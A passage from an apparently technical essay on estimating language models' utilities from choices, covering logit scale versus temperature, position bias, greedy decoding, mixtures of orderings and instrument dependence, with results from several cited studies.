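| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answers | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4o mini | Answers | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.750 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Answers | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o | Answers | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.822 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Answers | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.425 |

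All twelve models are risk averse, and the largest β is less than four times the smallest. The spread still matters for an investor, because raising the standard deviation from 20% to 30% lowers utility as much as losing about 1.5 points of return for Qwen 3 8B and about 5.7 points for Ministral.

The 38-fold range in κ has a much larger effect on how consistently the models choose. Suppose each model values one portfolio 5 units of utility above another. In Llama 3.1 8B the logit gap is 5 × 0.039, or about 0.19, and at T = 1 the model picks the better portfolio 55% of the time. In Gemma 4 the gap is 7.4, and the model picks the better portfolio 99.9% of the time. To choose as consistently as Gemma 4 does at T = 1, Llama would have to run at a temperature of about 0.026.

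The two Qwen models are close to a real example of Alder and Birch. Their β values differ by only 8%, but the 14B model's κ is twice the 8B model's. The 14B model at T = 2 should therefore make nearly the same choices as the 8B model at T = 1.

Among the seven open-weight models, the slope on return varies 38-fold and the slope on risk 19-fold, but the ratio between them varies less than fourfold. Most of the variation in the raw coefficients is therefore shared between the two attributes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes some researchers' argument that consumers show a similar pattern. They attribute much of the variation in people's attribute weights to a pure scale effect, in which all of one person's weights are larger or smaller together.

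### Why the two groups' κ values are not like for like

No model follows μ − βR exactly, and this affects the linear regression and the maximum-likelihood fit differently. If the leftover part of the logit gap is unrelated to return and risk, it adds scatter around the regression line but does not systematically change its slope. In the maximum-likelihood fit, which is a logit model of sampled answers, the same variation makes the slopes smaller.

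The sociologist Carina Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* that a logit model fixes the variance of its error term in advance, so the coefficients shrink when the unexplained variation exceeds that amount. In her artificial example, intelligence and sex both affect whether a student goes to university but are unrelated to each other. The coefficient on intelligence is 0.99 when the model includes sex and 0.80 when it does not. In an ordinary linear regression, leaving out a variable unrelated to the others would not cause this drop.

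Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give a standard approximation for the size of the effect. If the leftover variation is normally distributed with standard deviation s, in logits, then at T = 1

estimated κ ≈ κ / √(1 + c²s²), where c = 16√3 / (15π) ≈ 0.588

With a true κ of 0.5 and s = 2, the square root is 1.54 and the estimate is 0.32. The approximation slightly understates the shrinkage. When s is 2, it predicts an estimate of 0.65 for a true coefficient of 1, but the average estimate in Mood's simulation of that case was 0.61.

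The closed models' κ values are therefore probably too low compared with the open-weight ones, by an amount that differs from model to model. The pseudo-R² values, which measure how well the fitted formula predicts the answers, weakly suggest that the shrinkage could be considerable for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.425) and minor for Gemini (0.886). But a pseudo-R² can also be low because the choices really are close to even, in which case the formula could be exactly right and still predict individual answers badly. The R² of a regression on logits does not have this problem, so Llama 3.1 8B can have an R² of 0.886 despite being the least decisive of the twelve models. The two kinds of R² are also not comparable.

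Position bias adds to the discrepancy. Combining the logits from the two orders cancels the bias in each menu for the open-weight models, but the constant α in the closed-model fit removes only the average bias. The bias varied across menus in several of the open-weight models. If it also varies in the closed models, that variation adds to what the fit leaves unexplained and lowers κ further.

With little extra work, a researcher could compare the two groups fairly by using the recorded logits to simulate twenty answers per menu from each open-weight model, then estimating κ from those answers as if the model were closed. The drop from the logit-based κ would show how much the estimate falls when it relies on sampled answers instead of logits.

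None of this distorts β much, because β is a ratio of two coefficients from the same model. Mood notes that omitted variation of this kind does not change the signs or relative sizes of coefficients within one model.

### Changing the wording, the menus and the temperature

Buchanan and Foster repeated the open-weight estimates with two other prompts. One listed the options in a compact table-like format, and the other replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms. Changing the temperature cannot affect the estimates of β, but they were quite sensitive to wording. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both alternative prompts. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-highest β of the seven in the original prompt (0.0091) but by far the lowest in the compact one (0.00015, close to indifference to risk). The fourfold range of β therefore applies only to the original prompt.

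By contrast, the models ranked in the same order by κ under the original and compact prompts, and under the third prompt only Qwen 3 8B changed its position relative to the others. The κ values were less stable than the ranking, and Llama 3.1 8B's value fell by almost half under the compact prompt. Still, κ looks more like a lasting characteristic of each model than β does.

A small κ also helps explain why β moved so much in Llama. In the compact prompt, the slope of its logit gap on risk weakened by about 0.00035 per unit of R, which removed nearly the whole slope. The same absolute change would have altered β by about 5% in Gemma 4, whose slope on risk is 0.0066. So although β does not depend on κ in principle, influences on the logits that would hardly matter in a model with a larger κ can overturn the apparent trade-offs of a model with a small one.

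Changing the selection of menus had the opposite effect. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their chosen menus with random ones from the same grid, β changed by at most 12%, but κ rose in every model, by 7% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 25% to 47% in the others. The original algorithm favours large differences between portfolios, so the random menus contained more small ones. κ probably rose because logit gaps grow less than proportionally with utility differences, which makes the slope steeper in a sample with more small differences. If so, a single κ cannot convert small and large logit gaps into utility equally well.

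Four models were also allowed to explain their reasoning before answering. κ nearly doubled in Qwen 3 8B, more than doubled in Ministral and rose from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed in Gemma 2. β fell in two models and rose in two. A few sentences of reasoning can therefore change the measured scale by more than the gap between most neighbouring models in the table.

Buchanan and Foster propose a check on the effect of temperature but report no results from it. A researcher would repeat the sampled-answer estimate at several fixed temperatures and confirm that β stays the same and that γ₁ multiplied by T always gives the same κ.

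The check would be worth running because it could also detect the shrinkage described above. Leftover variation in the logits is also divided by T, so the estimate still depends on temperature after multiplying by T, and the approximation becomes κ / √(1 + c²s²/T²). With a true κ of 0.5 and s = 2, the estimates would be about 0.20 at T = 0.5, 0.32 at T = 1 and 0.43 at T = 2. If κ seems to rise with temperature, the utility formula is probably missing something, and the estimates at higher temperatures are closer to the truth, though they need more answers.

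### Adding a third portfolio

Before interpreting any of these numbers as utilities, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the models choose consistently enough to have a utility function. Three of their tests use only the direction of each preference, so κ and T cannot affect the underlying result. All twelve models favoured the better portfolio whenever one had both higher return and lower risk. Their preferences also crossed indifference as expected when one portfolio gradually turned into another. Preferences were rarely cyclic, although Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.857 on that test, where 1 is perfect.

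The models did much worse on two tests whose scores depend on the size of logit gaps. In the first, both options were the same portfolio, yet most models strongly favoured one of the labels. The second tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change the odds between A and B. Adding portfolio C, which was worse than both A and B in return and in risk, changed those odds in all twelve models. Softmax guarantees this independence only if the logits of A and B stay the same, and a model computes new logits for every prompt.

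The score for this test is 2 / (1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds of A over B. A score of 1 means no change. Since D is proportional to κ/T, a model with a small κ gets a misleadingly high score. Inverting the formula gives the typical change in log-odds, and dividing that by κ converts it to points of expected return. The results are approximate because they are calculated from each model's average score.

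| Model | Score | Change in log-odds | Same change in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

Gemma 4 has the worst score of the seven and the smallest change in points of return. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, but its change is more than twice Gemma 4's. Gemma 4's violation is one of the largest in the study in log-odds, as Buchanan and Foster say, but this is misleading as a comparison of how far an irrelevant option distorts the models' valuations.

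These failures are a serious problem for measuring magnitudes. Either the utility difference between A and B depends on what else is in the menu, or κ does, and the formula allows for neither. Suppose Gemma 4 has a logit gap of 7.4 between two portfolios and the third option reduces it by 2.7. The share of choices going to the better portfolio falls only from 99.9% to 99.1%, so a forecast of the model's choices would hardly change, but the estimated utility difference falls by more than a third. Buchanan and Foster similarly conclude that the ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable while the intensity of preference is not, and that the instability shows up in choices only near indifference.

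### What κ measures

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the scale. Buchanan and Foster (2026) call the logit "a cardinal utility index over tokens" in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, the slides for a conference talk. In a cardinal index, the size of the differences is meaningful as well as the order. On this view, a logit gap of 4 shows a preference twice as strong as a gap of 2, and it is natural to say that a model intensely prefers some portfolios, as their later paper does.

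The evidence for that view is fairly good within one model and one prompt. The simple formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps, which would be very unlikely if the sizes of the gaps were arbitrary. The effects of menu selection and of the third portfolio show that the index is only approximate. Comparing two models requires both a cardinal index in each and matching units, and the good fit is not evidence that the units match.

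Another approach is to estimate the scale and set it aside. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits an inverse temperature, which plays the role of κ/T and captures how sensitive choices are to differences in expected utility. It treats this sensitivity as separate from the model's attitude to risk, which lies in the utility function. The study also requires a check that the fitted function predicts the model's choices well before it is used to describe that attitude. Helzner gives his similar sensitivity parameter a little more meaning by using it to compare conditions within one experimental design, but he rejects it as an absolute ranking of how rational models are. He also points out that his choice model cannot separate noise from distorted beliefs or a dislike of unknown probabilities, so a low sensitivity may come from a preference that the analyst left out.

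Some researchers doubt that language models have a utility function to measure. Nottingham reports in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* becoming less convinced that models maximise utility after a year of trying to extract their utility functions. One reason is Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist when the wording or context changes, and weak ones, which show up in averages over many trials but flip under other conditions. The LessWrong forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* also cautions that a model's answers could come from algorithms unrelated to preferences as people understand them.

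Paleka's sense of "strong" is different from a large logit gap, though the portfolio data suggest some connection. Gemma 4, with the largest κ, had nearly the same β in all three prompts, and the two models with the smallest κ had the least stable values. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and the connection may be purely arithmetic, since a rewording that shifts every model's logits by similar amounts has a larger relative effect where the gaps are small. A researcher would learn more about how robust preferences are by testing them under several wordings than by measuring κ.

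The best evidence on where κ comes from is an experiment in which Buchanan and Foster chose its value themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion, β*. For each training menu, they computed a target logit gap, κ(Δμ − β*ΔR), and penalised the model for deviating from it. Further terms in the objective discouraged position bias and other inconsistencies.

One version had a target β* of 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk, and another had a target of 0.0045. On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report, 0.000003 and 0.000017, put both targets outside. These differences are too small to affect most choices between portfolios.

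They also had to choose κ to get logit targets. By default, they set it from the spread of the original model's logit gaps. For the nearly risk-neutral version, this default made the training signal too weak for their low-precision arithmetic, so they tried fixed values of 1, 2 and 4 in three otherwise identical runs. The resulting models had κ values of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. For a utility difference of one percentage point, these models choose the better portfolio about 73%, 88% and 98% of the time at T = 1. A single model with a κ of 1 would produce the same three shares at temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

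Training can therefore set κ almost exactly without changing the intended trade-off between return and risk. Someone who interprets κ as intensity of preference could reply that the third model cares four times as much about return as the first. The choices are consistent with this, but intensity of preference would then depend on a number that the researchers picked for numerical convenience. For it to mean more than that, the third model would have to differ in some other way that people associate with caring more, such as giving up more of something outside the portfolio menus to get the better return. Without such evidence, it seems more sensible to regard κ as a product of training that affects how consistently a model chooses.

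The three runs differed, however, in their scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fell from 0.948 with a κ of 1 to 0.496 with a κ of 4. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger κ makes the model more sensitive to the content of the options, so that a third portfolio prompts it to re-evaluate the first two. Part of the fall is built into the score, because quadrupling κ would have lowered it to about 0.80 even if the distortion had stayed the same in points of return. But the distortion also grew, from about 0.10 points of return to about 0.28. Training for sharper choices therefore also made the valuations less consistent here. Lowering the sampling temperature could not have done this, because it leaves the logits unchanged.

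## Choices at temperature zero: where variation comes from without random decoding

At a temperature of zero, the decoding software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Apart from small numerical irregularities, a model then gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. The answer shows which option has the higher logit but not by how much, and repeating the prompt adds no information. Researchers still fit logit models to greedy answers. They get finite coefficients because the options change from prompt to prompt and no simple formula predicts every answer. The size of those coefficients depends on how much of the variation in answers the formula fails to explain, so it does not measure the effective scale κ/T.

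### Booking a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differ in view (city or harbour), floor, access to a hotel club, the contents of the free minibar, a guest smartphone, the right to cancel, and price, which runs from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. These attributes combine into 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random, using each room once, to make 240 dilemmas. Each model answered every dilemma with A or B at temperature zero, then did so again with the order of the two rooms swapped.

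They fitted a multinomial logit to each set of 240 answers, with a coefficient β for every attribute and a constant for option B. Willingness to pay is the price increase that would cancel the benefit of an amenity:

WTP = −(β_amenity / σ_amenity) / (β_price / σ_price)

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the attributes. The researchers standardised each attribute before fitting, so the formula uses these terms to convert the result back into Hong Kong dollars. The table shows results for the first order of the rooms, except for the pseudo-R², which is averaged over both orders. The last column comes from a 2015 survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, which Reusens and colleagues use as a reference point and not as a correct answer.

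| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 | |
| Coefficient on club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 | |
| WTP for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| WTP for free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |
| WTP for harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 | |

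Gemini's coefficient on club access is five times Llama's, but its coefficient on price is eleven times Llama's, so its implied willingness to pay for access is less than half of Llama's. Gemini's coefficients on most of the other attributes are also larger.

### What the error term stands for

A logit model assumes random errors, but greedy answers contain almost no randomness. Reusens and colleagues argue that the model is still valid because the error term represents unobserved variation between dilemmas, not variation between repeated answers to the same dilemma. Economists often think of shoppers this way. A shopper's choice may involve no randomness and still look partly random to an analyst who can't see all the reasons for it.

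The algebra in the argument is sound, but "unobserved" is an odd word here because the analyst has recorded every attribute in the prompt. Any variation the formula doesn't explain must come from how the model combines the attributes, the order of the rooms or quirks of the wording. For example, the club might increase a model's preference for a cheap room more than for an expensive one, and a formula that only adds up the attributes would treat this difference as error.

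The logit gap between two rooms can be written as κΔV + e, where ΔV is the utility difference that the formula captures and e is the remainder, with a standard deviation of s logits across dilemmas. At temperature zero, the model picks room A whenever this gap is positive. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales κ and s equally and changes none of the answers, so κ and s can affect the fitted coefficients only through their ratio, κ/s.

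The approximation used earlier for the portfolio study gives the same result. The fitted slope on utility is about

κ / √(T² + c²s²), where c ≈ 0.588

which becomes roughly 1.7κ/s when T is zero. With κ = 0.5 and s = 2, the slope is 0.32 at T = 1, 0.37 at T = 0.7 and 0.43 at T = 0. It stops growing at that point because the unexplained part of the logits remains after the random decoding has gone.

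If the imaginary models Alder and Birch booked hotel rooms at temperature zero, and all of Birch's logit gaps were twice Alder's, they would answer all 240 dilemmas identically and get identical coefficients. Greedy decoding therefore removes any general difference in sharpness between models, whereas choice frequencies at T = 1 still reflect it. The scale of the coefficients then depends on how well the attributes explain the choices. Gemini's large coefficients show that a weighted sum of seven attributes predicts its bookings very well, as its pseudo-R² of 0.92 also suggests, but they don't show that its preferences about hotel rooms are strong.

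When the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Reusens and colleagues could not fit their statistical model to these choices, because when one attribute predicts every answer, the best-fitting coefficient on it is infinite. Gemini would have made the same choices whether its logit gaps were 0.1 or 10. The choices do give some information about trade-offs, however. No combination of amenities that Gemini rejected was worth more to it than the saving on offer, which was sometimes only HK$400, the smallest price difference between two rooms.

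### How well willingness to pay holds up

The change in what the scale measures doesn't affect willingness to pay, which is the ratio of the amenity coefficient to the price coefficient. Both coefficients are divided by s, so it cancels out. This holds only if the unexplained part varies about equally in all the dilemmas. If a model chose more erratically in dilemmas involving the club, the ratio would be slightly wrong.

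Reusens and colleagues also repeated the experiment ten times in each order at a temperature of 0.7, and the estimates of willingness to pay were similar to those at zero. This is a better test than the correlation between utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because it compares the quantity the study reports. The individual runs varied most for Llama and least for Gemini. The comparison covers only ratios of coefficients, so it does not show how much the coefficients themselves shrank.

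Other changes moved the ratios a lot. When the prompt mentioned club access without describing the breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Adding a sentence about beautiful boats and sunsets more than quadrupled willingness to pay for the harbour view in Llama and GPT-4o, and nearly doubled it in Gemini. Swapping the two rooms reduced Llama's willingness to pay for the view from HK$511 to HK$193 and raised GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365.

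The ratio is also unreliable when price hardly affects choices. For a business traveller whose company pays for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, though no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. That estimate is an extrapolation from a price coefficient close to zero, and the data show only that price had little influence on Gemini's choices under this description. When Reusens and colleagues added three examples of the traveller choosing expensive rooms, Gemini's price coefficient became positive, and the formula then gave a negative value for every amenity.

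### Counting wins between films

In rankings, too, differences between items replace random decoding as the source of variation. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models at temperature zero which of two films they preferred. The 200 films included 80 critically acclaimed films that were not major box-office successes, 80 commercial hits without such acclaim, and 40 films with both. Each model made 20,000 comparisons in five runs. In all eight models, the acclaimed films won most of their matchups with the commercial hits, from 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for GPT-5.4.

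Jee and Shaw first checked how deterministic the models were by sending the same comparisons ten times. On average, between 95.9% and 100% of the answers agreed with the majority answer for that pair. Answers varied mostly when the two films had similar fitted strengths. Because the answers varied so little, GPT-5.4's 88% is the share of matchups that acclaimed films won. A slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so a model that slightly preferred the acclaimed film in every pair would score 100%.

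In each of the four model families, the larger model favoured acclaimed films more than the smaller one did. General sharpness can't explain this because it doesn't affect greedy answers, so the finding is more secure than the rise in decisiveness in *Utility Engineering*, which sharpness alone could have produced. Position bias remains a possible explanation. Jee and Shaw randomised the order of the films, so a model that always picked the first film in some pairs would have chosen the acclaimed film in about half of them, moving its overall rate closer to 50%. If smaller models do this more often, part of the difference between sizes comes from position bias rather than preference.

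Jee and Shaw also fitted a Bradley-Terry strength to every film. They added a small artificial count to each film's wins to keep the strengths of undefeated films finite, then standardised the strengths within each model. The standardised strengths therefore can't show whether one model's preferences among films are stronger than another's.

The fitted Bradley-Terry models also gave less consistent answers than the language models did. Jee and Shaw counted cycles, in which a model picks film A over B, B over C and C over A. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the observed triples were cycles, depending on the language model. Simulated answers drawn from the fitted models produced between 16.1% and 19.9%, and coin tosses would produce 25%. Jee and Shaw conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is a conservative approximation. The ranking does seem quite coherent, but the fitted scale exaggerates how inconsistent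 the choices are, which makes it hard to interpret a strength difference as a probability of winning.

### From one greedy answer to twenty sampled ones

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some fields in each patient's description varied with a hidden group but could carry no information about the patient's risk. They replaced one patient's values in these fields with those the patient would have had in the other group, and measured the change in how often the model chose that patient. In the main experiment, with twelve fields and 80 labelled examples, this changed how often four models chose the patient by 21 to 29 percentage points on average.

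As a check, they compared one answer per prompt at temperature zero with twenty at temperature 1 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later release than the DeepSeek model in that experiment. The effects were about six points lower with twenty answers, but two main conclusions held under both methods: the model relied on uninformative fields, and its reliance barely increased as the fields became informative.

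The size of the effect can change because the greedy answer flips only when the logit gap crosses zero. Suppose new values raise the logit gap in favour of a patient by 1. If the gap goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the greedy answer flips, a change of 100 points, while the probability at T = 1 rises by 24 points, from 38% to 62%. If the gap goes from 1 to 2, the greedy answer stays the same, while the probability at T = 1 rises by 15 points, from 73% to 88%. If the gaps were spread evenly over a wide range, the average effect would be the same at any temperature. Many patient pairs with gaps near zero would therefore explain the smaller effect at T = 1. Neither method gives the logit shift itself, which was 1 in both examples.

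### When the slot outweighs the option

Position bias can be large compared with the preferences that researchers want to measure. In the hotel study, dividing the constant for option B by the coefficient on price gives the bias in money. Llama chose as if option A came with a discount of about HK$960 in the first order and HK$660 in the second. For Gemini, the discounts were about HK$100 and HK$150. GPT-4o slightly favoured option B.

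Researchers commonly present each pair in both orders and average the answers, which treats the two options equally but does not recover the strength of the preference. Let d be the logit gap due to the options themselves and b the advantage, in logits, of whichever option comes first. The average probability of choosing the preferred option is then

½ [Λ((d + b) / T) + Λ((d − b) / T)]

where Λ is the logistic function. With d = 1 and b = 3, the results are as follows.

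| T | Preferred option first | Preferred option second | Average | Gap estimated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 1.8% | 51% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 57% | 0.60 |

The last column takes the log-odds of the average and multiplies by T, which would give the correct gap of 1 if there were no position bias. Without the bias, the preferred option would win 88%, 73% and 62% of the time at these three temperatures, so lowering the temperature would make the preference look stronger. With the bias, lowering the temperature makes the preference look weaker. At low temperatures the first slot wins in both orders, and the average approaches 50%. (At temperatures well above 2, the average also falls back towards 50%, because all choices become random.)

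Only the ratios of d and b to T matter, so a sharper output distribution has the same effect as a lower temperature. If every logit doubled, making d = 2 and b = 6, the average at T = 1 would be 51% instead of 55%. A sharper model can therefore appear more indifferent than a flatter one, even when the ratio of preference to position bias is the same in both.

At temperature zero, the preferred option wins in both orders if the preference strength d is larger than the position bias b, and each option wins once if b is larger. Exact ties are too rare to matter. A score based on these results counts the pairs in which preference outweighs position bias, so it can rise because preferences are stronger or because the bias is weaker.

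Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities solves the problem in principle:

½ [(d + b) / T + (d − b) / T] = d / T

The position terms cancel, and multiplying by T gives d = 1 at all three temperatures. This calculation is easy with recorded logits but harder with sampled answers, because the estimated log-odds for an order are infinite if all the answers in that order agree. In the example, ten answers with the preferred option first would be unanimous 83% of the time at T = 1 but only 28% at T = 2.

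A researcher who has only samples can instead fit one position constant to all the pairs, as in the hotel study, but this removes only the average bias. In their portfolio data, Buchanan and Foster measured the bias in each menu by averaging the logit gap between the labels A and B over the original and mirrored orders, which cancels the preference and leaves the bias. The bias was concentrated in menus where the two portfolios had similar utilities, so a single constant would correct too little in close choices and too much in clear ones.

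### Picking the first option to show indifference

Mazeika and colleagues propose that position bias is a way models have learned to express indifference, rather than an error. A prompt that permits only "A" or "B" leaves no way to say that both are equally good, so an indifferent model might always answer "A". Averaging the two orders would then correctly give an even split. As evidence, they compare utility models fitted with and without this averaging, and show examples where GPT-4o always picks "A" at intermediate points of a trade-off but not at the extremes. They also find that order effects become rarer as models get larger, but remain even in frontier models.

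This account fits the portfolio results fairly well, since bias is concentrated in close menus and indifference should occur where utilities are similar. It is less convincing for small models. In the hotel study, Llama 3.2 3B chose the first room every time, whatever the price or amenities. To fit this account, the model would have to be indifferent between a basic room at HK$3,200 and a much better one at HK$1,600. More likely, the room descriptions barely affected its answer.

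Even where a model does use the first slot to signal indifference, an even split is consistent with a range of preferences. With b = 3, greedy answers are the same for d = 0 and d = 1. At T = 1, the averages are 50% and 55%, which twenty answers can't reliably tell apart. The logits distinguish them immediately. Someone who holds the indifference view could reply that a preference too weak to overcome the default slot is not a preference at all. That may be right for predicting choices, but it is a problem for estimating magnitudes, because the threshold for counting as a preference is then b, which varies between models and menus.

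### Several orderings in one model

So far, we have assumed that each model has a single set of utilities, which random decoding or position bias obscures. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that some models' choices combine several orderings. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

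If the choices came from a single ordering with identically distributed noise, they would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of this and compared the result with what sampling noise could produce. They rejected a single ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations remained significant when they analysed each prompt version and presentation order separately. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

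Chawla and colleagues present the test as evidence against models such as the one in *Utility Engineering*, but that model gives each outcome its own variance, which is enough to violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, with a σ of 3 for the first and 0.1 for the others. The second outcome then beats the third nearly every time, while the first beats it only 63% of the time despite having the highest mean. So the test rules out a single ordering only if the noise is equal across outcomes. A true cycle, like the one with the athlete, is stronger evidence, because independent normal noise can produce one only by chance. The film study's cycles are also hard to attribute to chance, since its models gave nearly the same answers every time, although the random order of the films may account for some of the cycles.

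In the alternative that Chawla and colleagues fit, each comparison first selects one of several orderings at random and then follows a Bradley-Terry rule for that ordering:

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) Λ(θ_Ak − θ_Bk)]

Here π_k is the share of comparisons that use ordering k, θ_Ak is the score of item A in that ordering, and α_k is the probability of answering at random.

Changing the temperature or rescaling the log-odds cannot turn such a mixture into a single utility scale. On a single scale, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each utility is added once and subtracted once. Suppose a model uses three orderings equally often to rank an extra hour, new books and a new heater for a library. The orderings are hour, books, heater; books, heater, hour; and heater, hour, books. If the model follows each ordering strictly, it chooses the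 hour over the books, the books over the heater, and the heater over the hour, each two thirds of the time. Each log-odds is 0.69 and their sum is 2.08, which stays above zero when multiplied by any positive number.

If the model answers with a single token, lowering the decoding temperature would not remove the cycle either. The two-thirds majorities at T = 1 would come from logit gaps of 0.69. At T = 0.5 each majority would rise to 80%, and at T = 0 the model would make the same cyclic choices every time.

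Mixtures also distort the apparent strength of preferences that contain no cycle. If a model strongly prefers the hour in 60% of its answers and the books in the other 40%, a single scale gives a logit gap of 0.41, which represents two strong, opposing preferences as one mild preference for the hour. Sharpening both orderings would hardly change the 60% share, so the usual relation between scale and choice frequency fails too.

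The evidence for several orderings varies a lot between models and tasks. Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for all the choices and rises as the choices are split more evenly among orderings.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
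| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a standard Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The exact counts of orderings are less reliable, because the fit allowed at most five and, in simulations, recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five. A value of 4.89 therefore mainly indicates that the choices are complicated. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on jokes also came from a fit that converged poorly.

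A mixture of orderings does not necessarily mean that a model holds several sets of values. It took about three orderings to describe DeepSeek-R1's choices about city populations, where there is a correct answer. One ordering put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the most common one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items. They acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings and that they have no independent confirmation that the inferred orderings exist inside the models. Whatever the cause, a single scale misdescribes these choices.

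### How much depends on the instrument

A model that orders outcomes consistently under one prompt may order them differently under another type of question. For a research sprint in August 2026, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five instruments to measure eight models' preferences over the same 15 outcomes for the models themselves, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations or doing repetitive work. One instrument is a forced choice like that of Mazeika and colleagues, and in another the model predicts its own forced choice. Two are ramps, which offer the model points along with a downside that increases in steps and record where it stops taking the points. One ramp describes the downside in numbers and the other in words. The last instrument is a direct question about the exchange rate between outcomes.

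Hung ran everything five times at temperature 1 and standardised the scores for each combination of model and instrument. Standardising removes uniform differences in scale, so any remaining disagreement is about the order and relative spacing of the outcomes. Hung then partitioned this disagreement with an analysis of variance.

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between repeated runs | 31.1% |
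| Outcomes rated differently by different instruments, in all models alike | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Outcomes rated differently from one another, in all models and instruments alike | 17.9% |
| Differences between models that all instruments share | 2.7% |

The instrument accounts for 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models (18.6 / (18.6 + 2.7), apart from rounding). To find out how much of this noisy estimates could produce, Hung simulated 200 studies in which every instrument measured the same underlying preferences. The simulated share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

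Greedy decoding could do little to make a model's measured profile more reproducible, judging by the same figures. Hung calculates a generalisability coefficient, the proportion of the variance in the profile that a new set of instruments and runs would reproduce. With one instrument and one run, it is 0.051. Averaging over unlimited runs would remove all the variation between runs but raise the coefficient only to 0.12, because the variation due to the instrument would remain. With five runs per instrument, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

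The instruments may disagree partly because they measure different things. Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice had almost no correlation with the numerical ramp (0.01) and a slightly negative one with the verbal ramp (−0.29). A forced choice compares two outcomes, whereas a ramp measures how much of an outcome the model will accept in return for points, so a chooser with perfectly stable preferences might rank outcomes differently in the two tasks. Hung also can't rule out that the verbal ramp's scores are reversed, because the ramp's wording for favourable outcomes was new.

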